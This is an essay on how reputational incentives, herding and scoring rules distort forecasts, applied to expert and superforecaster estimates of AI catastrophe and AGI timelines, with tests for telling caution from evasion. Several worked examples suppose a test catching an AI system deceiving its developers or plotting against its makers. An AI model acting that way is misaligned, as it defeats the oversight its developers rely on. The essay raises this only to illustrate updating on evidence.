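*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gives the classic account of reputational herding. A manager decides whether to invest after watching another manager decide. Employers can't observe her ability, so they judge her by what she chose and how it turned out. Scharfstein and Stein assume that able managers tend to notice the same true signs, while poor managers see only random noise. Two able managers will therefore usually agree, so disagreement makes both look worse. If the second manager copies the first and both fail, employers may blame bad luck that would have fooled anyone, but they are more likely to blame her if she fails alone. She may therefore copy the first manager even when her own information points the other way. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, calls this sharing the blame.

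Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding can happen even if able managers don't see the same evidence, simply because one outcome already looks much more likely than the other. Suppose everyone gives an event a 5% chance, and a forecaster has private evidence that raises her own estimate to 30%. Her audience will judge her by whether her evidence pointed the right way. If she reveals that it pointed towards the event, she has a 30% chance of looking good. If she pretends that it pointed away, she has a 70% chance, so she hides what she knows. Her audience learns nothing from her because they realise that anyone in her position would do the same. The consensus stays at 5%, even if many forecasters have private evidence for a higher figure.

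*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of this kind of model by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more honestly when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, although some of the other results did not fit it. For AI risk, the theory implies that someone who gives a catastrophe a 20% chance should expect to look like an alarmist four times out of five.

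Forecasters who predict a quantity instead of a yes-or-no event may report a figure between the consensus and their honest estimate, according to a model in Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). Suppose they are predicting what share of its customers a company will lose next year, and the consensus is 5%. One forecaster's private research points to 55%. She trusts her research and the consensus equally, so her honest estimate is 30%. If she says 30%, an audience that expects honesty can work out that her research pointed to 55%, which she expects to look about 25 percentage points too high. She does best to say 17.5%, because the audience will then infer that her research pointed to 30%, close to what she expects the true figure to be, and think her research was excellent.

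Shading a forecast works only on a trusting audience. Once listeners understand the incentive to shade, forecasters can convince them that the private evidence is above or below the consensus, but not by how much. The forecasts are then vague instead of shaded. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) points out that people can forecast poorly because they want to look like good forecasters.

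Forecasters can also agree for honest reasons. A forecaster who moves her estimate towards the others' because they may know something she doesn't should become more accurate, whereas doing so to look well informed makes her less accurate. An observer may not be able to tell which she is doing.

### The reward for standing out

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) describe a different incentive in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*. Many firms employ economists partly for publicity. The publisher of *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that collects economic forecasts, honours the previous year's most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner. Journalists write about the winners and rarely name the worst performers.

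Suppose 20 forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 4%, with other figures making up the rest. Those who are right share equally in publicity worth $1 million. If 19 of them say 2%, each can expect about $26,000, while the one who says 4% can expect $100,000. Others will therefore switch, until ten say 2% and two say 4%, and each of them can expect $50,000. The forecasts are now spread in the same proportions as the probabilities, even though all 20 forecasters believe the same thing. A wide range of published forecasts therefore doesn't prove that opinions vary widely.

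In this contest, an extreme forecaster has to be right occasionally. Laster and colleagues also consider a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card index where journalists kept phone numbers. Under this hypothesis, an economist can get publicity just by being consistently gloomy or cheerful, because reporters know whom to call when they want an extreme view.

### What economists do in practice

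Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth, made between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts from economists at industrial companies, which use them mainly for planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Those from independent forecasters, who have more to gain from publicity, differed by 0.82 points. Departing from the consensus did not make forecasters more accurate. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare. Four firms beat it in the first half, but none of those four did so in the second. The type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in how far forecasters departed from the consensus, so most of it had other causes, which could include honest disagreement.

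Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), growth forecasts in *Business Week* surveys from 1971 to 1992 moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus with every ten years of a forecaster's experience. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. The change was largest among 11 people who founded consulting firms named after themselves, so the need for publicity probably mattered more than age.

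Stark (1997) contradicted Lamont's results in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, and suggested that a difference in method between the two surveys might explain the conflict. The Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't publish forecasters' names, which ought to encourage honesty. But people in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send it the same numbers they prepare for the public.

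Marinovic and colleagues' own analysis of *Business Week* forecasts from 1972 to 2004 also points to exaggeration. They estimate that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 an honest forecaster would have given it. They acknowledge that overconfidence could produce the same result, since people who overrate their information also give it too much weight.

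Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, found that professional forecasters exaggerated what only they knew and played down what everyone knew. This fits the publicity explanation better, because people who want to stand out should do both, while people who overreact to news in general should overreact to all of it. The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, which the bank uses internally and publishes only after five years, showed neither error. Overconfidence could still explain the results if it applied only to private information and the Federal Reserve's staff were less prone to it. In their 2023 working paper, they estimate that forecasters' true disagreement is 20–80% smaller than it looks. Their model also implies that exaggeration makes the consensus *more* accurate, because forecasters reveal more of what they alone know and their errors cancel out.

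Marinovic and colleagues cite some studies that found exaggeration among stock analysts and others that found herding, especially when analysts were less experienced, uncertainty was greater or periods were longer. If herding also increased over longer periods outside finance, forecasts about 2100 would be particularly prone to it. *Implications of Herding Behavior for Earnings Estimation, Risk Assessment, and Stock Returns* adds that investors mistake the resulting agreement for low risk.

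### Vague words and round numbers

People can also hold back by not giving a number. Someone who says that AI "could" cause human extinction hasn't contradicted the sceptics in the 2023 project, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, or Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. She can claim foresight if things go badly, and nobody can prove her wrong if they go well. But vagueness may be honest, because a person without a precise belief has no precise number to report.

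An answer of 50% can mean that the event is as likely as not, or that the person has no idea. In surveys about unlikely events, the second kind of answer can pull up the mean. Suppose 90 people believe the risk is 2%, and ten others have no idea and write 50%. The mean is 6.8%, over three times what the 90 believe, while the median is still 2%. Such answers may be one reason the AI researchers' mean was so far above their median in the 2023 survey, but it's impossible to tell from the averages how many there were.

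Rounding makes little difference to an estimate of 40% but can greatly change a small one. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.12% but has to answer in whole percentages must write either 0%, which implies no risk, or 1%, which is about eight times what they believe.

Forecasters may also stay close to the status quo because it feels safe. Few people get blamed for missing a surprise that everyone else missed. But predictions of little change are often right, and in the 2022 tournament a rule that assumed no change did better than individual forecasters. Economists also sometimes overstate. Halperin and Mazlish studied average economic forecasts in 89 countries and found that unusually high or low ones tended to be too extreme.

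### Motives in the AI debate

Superforecasters have a reputation for sober judgement, and they may worry that a high estimate of AI risk would make them look gullible. But their reputation could also make them freer than newcomers to give an unpopular estimate. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own information more and can survive a mistake. Neither idea has been tested on forecasts of AI risk.

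Academics may fear that colleagues will dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction. Among AI safety researchers, however, it is unusual to think the risk is negligible, and someone who came to think so might lose colleagues' respect and a reason to stay in the job. Herding toward colleagues' views could therefore lower academics' estimates and raise those of safety researchers.

Mild herding within each group can't explain the gap between the groups' medians. If everyone moves part of the way towards their own group's median, the group looks more united than it is, but the median doesn't change. To create a gap, people would have to shade their forecasts towards something else, such as what journalists consider reasonable, or herd so strongly that an outdated consensus survived. The 2023 project is weak evidence that fear of public embarrassment isn't the main explanation, because its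 published data use aliases and the two groups still finished almost as far apart as they began. But the participants had to defend their views to one another on video calls, so some social pressure remained.

Leaders of AI companies have motives both to overstate AI's risks and to play them down. Bold claims about AI's power, and even its dangers, may impress investors, while reassurance may keep customers calm and regulators away. The closest evidence comes from finance, where research cited by Marinovic and colleagues found that optimistic stock analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate but less optimistic ones. But Laster and colleagues found little sign that economists in any particular industry leaned towards high or low growth forecasts, so we can't assume that people forecast whatever suits their employers.

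Safety advocates may gain donations and attention by raising alarm, and commentators can build an audience by dismissing the danger. If the Rolodex hypothesis applies to AI, a journalist arranging a debate will call one person known for predicting doom and another for ridiculing it. That would make the public debate more extreme than experts' private views, but nobody seems to have measured whether it is.

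People can also select themselves by belief without any dishonesty, as when those already worried about AI go into AI safety. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger said self-selection may have affected both sides of the 2022 tournament. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Karger was less concerned about the missing experts, since the experts who took part gave estimates similar to those in earlier surveys. If both absences affected the results, the gap between the groups is wider than the tournament's figures show.

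A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a motive to distort it. A company that sells flood insurance profits from fear of floods, but the river may still rise. A motive also doesn't prove that anyone has distorted a forecast. Stock analysts often start with high profit forecasts and lower them as the results approach, and a common explanation is that they want to please company managers. But *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* reports a similar pattern in growth forecasts by economists affiliated with the Federal Reserve, who have no such motive.

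A listener who knew exactly how an incentive distorted a forecast could undo the distortion. In the example about customers, someone who knew that the forecaster reported only half her distance from the consensus could double the reported distance and recover her real estimate of 30%. With AI risk, nobody knows how large the distortions are, and for company leaders even the direction is unclear. Readers who corrected only the estimates they disliked would add another bias.

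### What scoring can and can't fix

Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 30% and says 30% has an expected score of 0.42 (lower is better), while saying 5% to match the consensus would worsen it to 0.545. If she is paid for good scores, she has a reason to say 30% despite the consensus.

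That reason is much weaker for probabilities near zero. Someone who believes the probability is 3% but reports 0.38% worsens her expected score by only about 0.0014, roughly a ninetieth of the penalty in the previous example. Even a slight fear of looking foolish could outweigh that penalty.

A prize for the best score can also bring back exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten independent events has an 80% chance. If she says 100% for all of them, she has about an 11% chance of a perfect score, which she could never get by saying 80%. In a large contest where only first place wins a prize, the gamble may be worth it.

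A forecaster who predicts the chance of human extinction can collect a reward only if humanity survives. If it does, a forecast of 0% earns a perfect score, whether she privately believes the risk is 1% or 60%. A scoring rule that normally encourages honesty would therefore encourage everyone to say 0%.

The 2022 tournament avoided this problem by using reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. But if participants expect others to overstate or understate their beliefs, they will score best by predicting those distorted answers. Organisers can use proper scores, which reward honest forecasts, for AI accidents and smaller disasters, because people would survive to pay the winners. However, a forecaster could be honest about those events and still hold back about extinction.

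## How can one tell reasoned caution from reluctance to commit?

Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. One has weighed the arguments and believes 1%. The other privately believes 10% but finds 1% easier to defend. Nobody can tell them apart from that number alone, but their answers to other questions may reveal the difference. Five tests can help. They also work on people who make bold predictions, who may be overstating what they believe. The tests only check whether forecasters believe their own numbers, so someone who passes all five may still be wrong.

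### Does the forecaster say what would change the number?

A person with a considered view can usually give a number, some reasons for it and an event that would change it. The sceptics in the 2023 project gave all three, and estimated how much a particular finding would change their numbers. No event could prove "It's too early to say" wrong, though it may sound wiser than giving a number.

In an essay on predictable changes of mind, Carlsmith shows how to question someone who is waiting for better evidence. He imagines a sceptic who will keep her estimate of AI risk below 0.1% until the case for it appears in a journal such as *Nature*. One can ask her how likely such a paper is in the next five or ten years, and how far it would move her. If she thinks it is 10% likely and would raise her estimate above 1%, she has contradicted herself, because that possibility alone should already put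 her estimate above 0.1%.

Bold forecasts can be just as hard to test as cautious ones. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks how probable the company thinks that is. Some of Anthropic's statements, with phrases like "we expect", suggest more than 50%, but others don't. If the date passes without AGI, the company could say it had only meant that AGI was possible.

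The Redwood post's forecast is easier to check. It predicts that AI will roughly double the speed of research engineering at leading AI companies by early 2027. That may already look too cautious. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. Doubling the pace of all progress is harder than doubling the output of engineers, because progress also depends on computing power. Readers can notice the possible mistake only because the forecast included a figure and a date.

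The *AI 2027* team also told readers how events would change its forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They calculated that, at the same pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027.

Someone can fail this test for good reasons. Carlsmith imagines a person who has to give the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40, and her questioner accuses her of becoming ten billion times more confident in a second without any evidence, though she never believed either number. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk of doom from AI at one in five million, but he also doubts that estimating the risk makes methodological sense, and someone who can explain that doubt isn't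 dodging the question.

Strong benchmark results may also be the wrong test of a forecast that human-level AI will take decades, even though they seem the obvious one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone who makes such a forecast may expect high scores but think they reveal little about how close human-level AI is. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up whose founders expect a longer wait.

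A precisely worded question can also exclude relevant events. In Wave 9 of LEAP, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute says the suspension doesn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Anyone who thought such intervention unlikely is still technically right, but should probably be less confident.

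### Does the caution appear only for strange conclusions?

People often decline to estimate AI risk because, they say, nobody can forecast the unprecedented. If that is their real reason, they should be equally reluctant to forecast other unprecedented events. If they hesitate only when the answer might sound foolish, they are more likely to be protecting their reputation.

To tell the two apart, we need a question that is about as hard as forecasting an AI catastrophe but less embarrassing to answer. In Wave 9, the panel estimated how many of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two would if AI progress is rapid. That forecast concerns the political effects, 14 years ahead, of technology that doesn't exist yet. Someone who is happy to make it but thinks an AI catastrophe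 is beyond forecasting should be able to explain the difference. She might have a good explanation, since there are records of past democratic collapses to work from.

Worried people can be selective about evidence. Carlsmith remembers overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept observations as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. That can't be right, because if catching an AI system deceiving its developers would raise someone's estimate of the risk, looking properly and finding no deception has to lower it. The same rule applies to a sceptic who finds every good test result reassuring and dismisses every bad one as contrived.

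However, the two changes needn't be the same size. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks a test has a 5% chance of catching an AI system plotting against its makers, which would raise her estimate to 50%. If the test finds nothing, she should lower her estimate only to 18.4%. Anyone who sees only the small drop may think she is stubborn, even though she is treating both results fairly.

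Some extra caution about strange conclusions is reasonable, but it should apply to both sides. The concerned group in the 2023 project thought it just as strange to expect people to live safely alongside machines smarter than them.

### What do people say anonymously, in private or with money at stake?

If people shade their public forecasts to protect their reputations, they should give different answers when they are anonymous. The cleanest test would be to ask a large group of experts the same question, after telling a randomly chosen half that their names will be published and the rest that they will be anonymous. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure the effect of publicity. Comparing one person's public and private remarks is less reliable, because she may be answering different questions. In private she may say what her own reasoning suggests, and in public what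 she believes after taking into account the views of people who disagree with her.

Private remarks aren't always more honest than published ones. Someone whose friends all work on AI safety may exaggerate her fears when talking to them and publish a more sober estimate.

Bold public claims sometimes rest on milder forecasts. The title and story of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the writers expected superintelligence in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. For example, a person might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 65% chance that AGI will come later. Readers who saw only the title would have thought the writers surer of 2027 than they were.

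People who exaggerate their beliefs can expect to lose money betting on them, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. A worried person can still bet by taking the money first. She receives $100 now and promises to repay a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. At 4% interest, $100 grows to $148 in ten years, so $148 would be a fair repayment if survival were certain. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within the decade, she should be willing to promise up to $296. If she won't promise even $200, she may not believe the chance is 50%.

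The same bet is almost useless for telling small probabilities apart. Someone who puts the chance of extinction in those ten years at 3% should be willing to promise about $153, and someone who puts it at 0.38% about $149. A lender would worry far more about whether the borrower would pay than about a four-dollar difference. People also turn down bets because they are short of money or dislike gambling, and a rich person might accept one for the publicity.

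### Do the conditional forecasts fit together?

A person who gives only one number can choose whichever sounds best. It is harder to choose several that sound good and also agree with one another. If AI progress must be either slow or rapid, and *w* is the probability that it is rapid, then:

Overall risk = *w* × (risk if rapid) + (1 − *w*) × (risk if slow)

We can rearrange this to find the *w* that someone's answers imply. It is the overall risk minus the slow-progress risk, divided by the rapid-progress risk minus the slow-progress risk. Wave 9 supplies the risks for each scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave the overall figures in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*. These are the median expert's answers for an AI catastrophe:

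| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall | Implied weight on rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 37.5% |

Both scenarios describe progress up to 2030, so the weight should be the same in every row. The first two rows agree closely, but the third doesn't. With a weight of 25%, the overall risk by 2100 would be 4%, not 5%.

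We can't conclude that any expert was inconsistent, because medians don't have to combine in the way that one person's answers do. Here is an invented panel of three people, all perfectly consistent and all giving rapid progress a 25% chance:

| Risk by 2100 | If slow | If rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 6% | 2.25% |
| Second expert | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Third expert | 4% | 10% | 5.5% |
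| Median | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The medians are exactly those of the real panel, and they imply a weight of 37.5%, which none of the three experts gave.

The formula also leaves out moderate progress, which LEAP treats as a third scenario. Suppose the experts thought slow progress 30% likely, moderate progress 60% and rapid progress 10%. Those weights produce all three overall figures if the risk with moderate progress is about 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5.7% by 2100. Each of these risks lies between the figures for slow and rapid progress, so the experts' answers could be consistent even if they gave rapid progress much less than a 25% chance.

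A related check is to compare the non-AI risk implied by the experts' forecasts under rapid and slow AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. AI accounts for 10 points of that, which leaves about 5 for everything else. If progress is slow, the experts attribute about 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. The two remainders should be similar if the pace of AI has little effect on other dangers, although some panellists thought AI was becoming involved in all of them.

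The test works best on one person's answers. Carlsmith applied it to his own 2021 estimates for 2070, which were 65% for powerful, goal-directed AI and 5% for an existential catastrophe. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8%, which implies he would be about 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe if such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than that. He had given a figure that felt right without considering what it implied about his confidence once such machines existed.

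He illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, which was years away when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be alarmingly clever, and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall estimate should be 42%. But if she only asks herself how likely doom is in general, she may say 10%. Even if she considers the two cases, she may underestimate how she would react to a clever model, predict that she would put the chance of doom at only 20%, and end up with 18% overall.

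The 2023 survey of AI researchers contains another inconsistency. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that the survey's median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The earlier date is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the later one is for machines that can do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer. The researchers may well have meant both answers, but they can't have thought much about how the two fit together.

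Consistent forecasts show that someone has done the arithmetic, but the numbers can still be wrong. A forecaster who answers 0% to everything is perfectly consistent, and so is one who chooses the overall figure first and adjusts the rest to match.

### Can forecasters see their own changes coming?

A forecast should also be consistent with the forecasts its maker expects to give later. Suppose a forecaster will soon learn whether some event E has happened. Her estimate of the risk is now:

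P(disaster) = P(E) × P(disaster if E) + P(not E) × P(disaster if not E)

Once she knows whether E happened, her new estimate will be one of the two conditional probabilities on the right side of the formula. The average of those two estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals her present estimate, so her expected revision is zero.

Forecasters can still often predict which way their confidence will move. Carlsmith gives the example of someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. There is a 99% chance that her confidence will rise by one percentage point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99. The average change is zero, but she can be almost certain that her confidence will rise.

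Usually, people who think something is false should expect to become surer that it is false as evidence comes in. Carlsmith asks whether people who dismiss AI risk expect to feel calmer each year, or secretly expect to become more worried. A sceptic who keeps getting more worried has something to explain, but there are exceptions, such as an example Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace. A boat is on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill everyone on board, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%.

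Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position. She should expect to become more worried as AGI gets closer, at least for a while, but only up to a limit. The passengers can't foresee a rise from 8% to 50%, and Carlsmith's 2021 numbers allowed for a rise from 5% to only about 8% once powerful AI existed. By the following year, he had more than doubled his 5% estimate.

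The same reasoning limits how often a small probability can become a large one. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 1,000 separate dangers a 1% chance, so about ten should happen. If she later raises her estimate for some of them to 10%, one in ten of those should happen. At most 100 can ever reach 10%, because otherwise more than ten would be expected to happen. In general, a calibrated probability that starts at *p* reaches a higher value *q* at most *p*/*q* of the time. The rule also limits how often a probability can fall, if we apply it to the probability that the disaster doesn't happen.

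| Estimate now | Later estimate | Highest chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3% | 13% |
| 3% | 12% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 3% | 0.38% | 97% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |

Someone with the 2022 superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% should have been at least 87% sure that their estimate would never rise to the AI experts' 3%. The experts could easily have expected their own estimate to fall to 0.38%, as it would if the danger slowly passed. The rule is most restrictive for extreme estimates. A person who puts the risk at Thorstad's one in five million can allow at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%. If an impressive new model would raise it that far, she must have thought such a model almost impossible. The same limit applies to pessimists, since someone who is 99% sure of doom can allow at most a 2% chance that their estimate will ever fall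 to 50%.

A forecaster who makes a large revision has sometimes just noticed a mistake. Carlsmith thinks that someone who put the risk at 0.1% last year and now believes it is 10% should say "oops". It would be worse to stay near 0.1% to look consistent. If audiences punish every large revision, forecasters will learn to hold back.

### How much movement is too much?

A person can also change her mind too often. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that coherent people must, on average, become more certain as they change their beliefs. For a belief with probability *p*, they measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. Over any period, a coherent forecaster's expected movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty.

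Their example is someone watching two tosses of a fair coin and estimating the chance that both will land heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she goes up to 50%, and the second toss then takes her to 0% or 100%. The movement is (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

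The equality holds because the expected revision is zero. If *p* is the old estimate and *r* the new one, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *r*). The first factor is known in advance and the second averages zero, so their product also averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters in the geopolitical tournament, who had estimated the chances of nearly 300 events. On average, they moved their estimates about 20% more than they should have. People who moved their estimates too much on one question tended to do so on others, so this seems to be a lasting habit. Prices in sports betting markets moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like noise.

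One person's record on one question is rarely enough to show a problem. Suppose someone starts at 10% and swings back and forth between 10% and 30%. Her initial uncertainty is 0.09 and each swing adds 0.04 to her total movement, so after three swings she has moved more than she should have expected to over the whole life of the question. But a coherent forecaster will sometimes move much more than average. By the simplest version of the test, she would need about 45 swings before the chance of a coherent forecaster moving that much fell below 5%. Carlsmith, whose own estimate has varied with his mood, passes on Grace's suggestion that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once. If so, an average over many days would be a better guide to what someone believes than any single answer.

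Too little movement in a forecast is even harder to detect. Augenblick and Rabin show that no single record of very small changes can prove that someone is irrational, because she may have learned little. A sceptic who has stayed at 1% for years might be refusing to commit to a higher figure, or might have seen nothing that should change her mind.

A period without disaster should often do little to lower someone's estimate of a risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers warnings that sending Ukraine new weapons could lead Russia to use a nuclear one. Suppose it is equally likely that each new kind of weapon carries a 2% risk and that none carries any. After three deliveries without a nuclear attack, the probability that the risk exists should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. If it were equally likely that each new AI model carried a 2% risk of disaster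 and that none carried any, even 30 safe releases would lower the probability that the risk exists only from 50% to about 35%. Someone who is still worried after those releases isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

People also tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. The same forecaster may therefore change her mind too much after a minor product launch and too little after a real breakthrough.

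### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its dates in both directions. By December 2025, its new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's median changed by a similar amount.

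In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an AI would exist by the end of 2028 that a company would choose over the world's best human AI researchers. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought this would probably happen during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Newspapers made the change in 2025 harder to follow. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, some compared Kokotajlo's later median with the year the team had originally thought most likely, which would make even an unchanged forecast look like a retreat. Several also mistook the default forecast on the project's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's. The team accepted part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

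These revisions seem fairly well justified. The forecasters didn't move in the same direction each time, as they would have if they were drifting towards a conclusion they already expected to reach. The team also had a good reason for the large change in November. It took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

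Whether it should have changed their minds so much depends on how good the estimate is. METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. At the bottom of that range, AI would have multiplied the pace by only about 1.2. The team extrapolated in several other ways and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but much of the evidence came from the same company.

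Other forecasters moved in the same direction that month. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, *'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That is a real reason that outsiders can check, but it would be stronger evidence of careful judgement if he had said beforehand that such an advance would change his mind.

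The researcher Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. We can't tell from the date alone whether he is being cautious for good reasons or is reluctant to give up an old view. But he also gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Someone avoiding commitment would be unlikely to give a number that people can hold against him in just over two years.

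80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes several groups of experts and forecasters moving their dates earlier, well before the changes of November 2026. So many revisions in one direction don't by themselves show that forecasters were holding back and should have moved sooner. Even if every revision were equally likely to go either way, one forecaster in eight would make four in a row in the same direction. Forecasters also read the same news, so when fifty of them move together, they may all be reacting to one event.

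Repeated surprises can also justify repeated revisions. In March 2025, Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and even those projections were too low. A forecaster who expected the trends to continue would have been surprised several times and should have revised their estimate several times. These revisions would be suspicious only if the forecaster had expected to make them. A good way to check is to ask forecasters where they expect their estimate to be in a year. If they say "probably a lot earlier", with no serious chance of it moving later, they should change it now.

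The rule about expected revisions also applies less exactly to dates than to probabilities. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2050, and an experiment next year will show which is right. Her median is 2050. The experiment will either move it to 2030 or leave it at 2050, which averages 2042 given her probabilities, so she can expect her median to move eight years earlier even though she has made no mistake. The rule does hold for her mean date, which is 2042 now and will, on average, still be 2042 after the experiment.

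A forecaster's median date can also change just because time passes. If she thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, her median is always about seven years away. Each year without AGI pushes her date back by a year, and critics may accuse her of moving the goalposts even though her yearly estimate hasn't changed.

Even a forecaster's mean estimates don't allow a strict test of how much their forecast moves. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be quite likely for some coherent person. A change in the mean from 2031 to 2028 would be large for someone who had been almost certain of 2031, but small for someone who thought any year from 2027 to 2060 was plausible. Probabilities don't have this problem because they are limited to between 0% and 100%.

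Readers should therefore judge forecasters by the probabilities they give for a fixed date. These can also make disagreements look smaller. Erdil's 20% for superhuman AI before 2029 isn't far from the 35% that the most cautious member of the AI Futures team gave for something similar a year earlier, even though medians of 2027 and 2040 seem far apart. If no such AI has appeared by 2029, both will have been wrong to some degree, and readers will learn more from how much they then revise their forecasts than from the dates they give today.

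## How much weight should an outsider give each side?

Most people can't wait until 2029 to form a view about AI risk, and they can't check the arguments as a specialist would. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) studies how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

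### What a novice can check

Credentials don't settle which side of the AI risk debate to trust. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both have outstanding ones, and they disagree sharply. "Superforecaster" is also a credential, but only for short-range questions, and there is no equivalent for predicting AI catastrophes.

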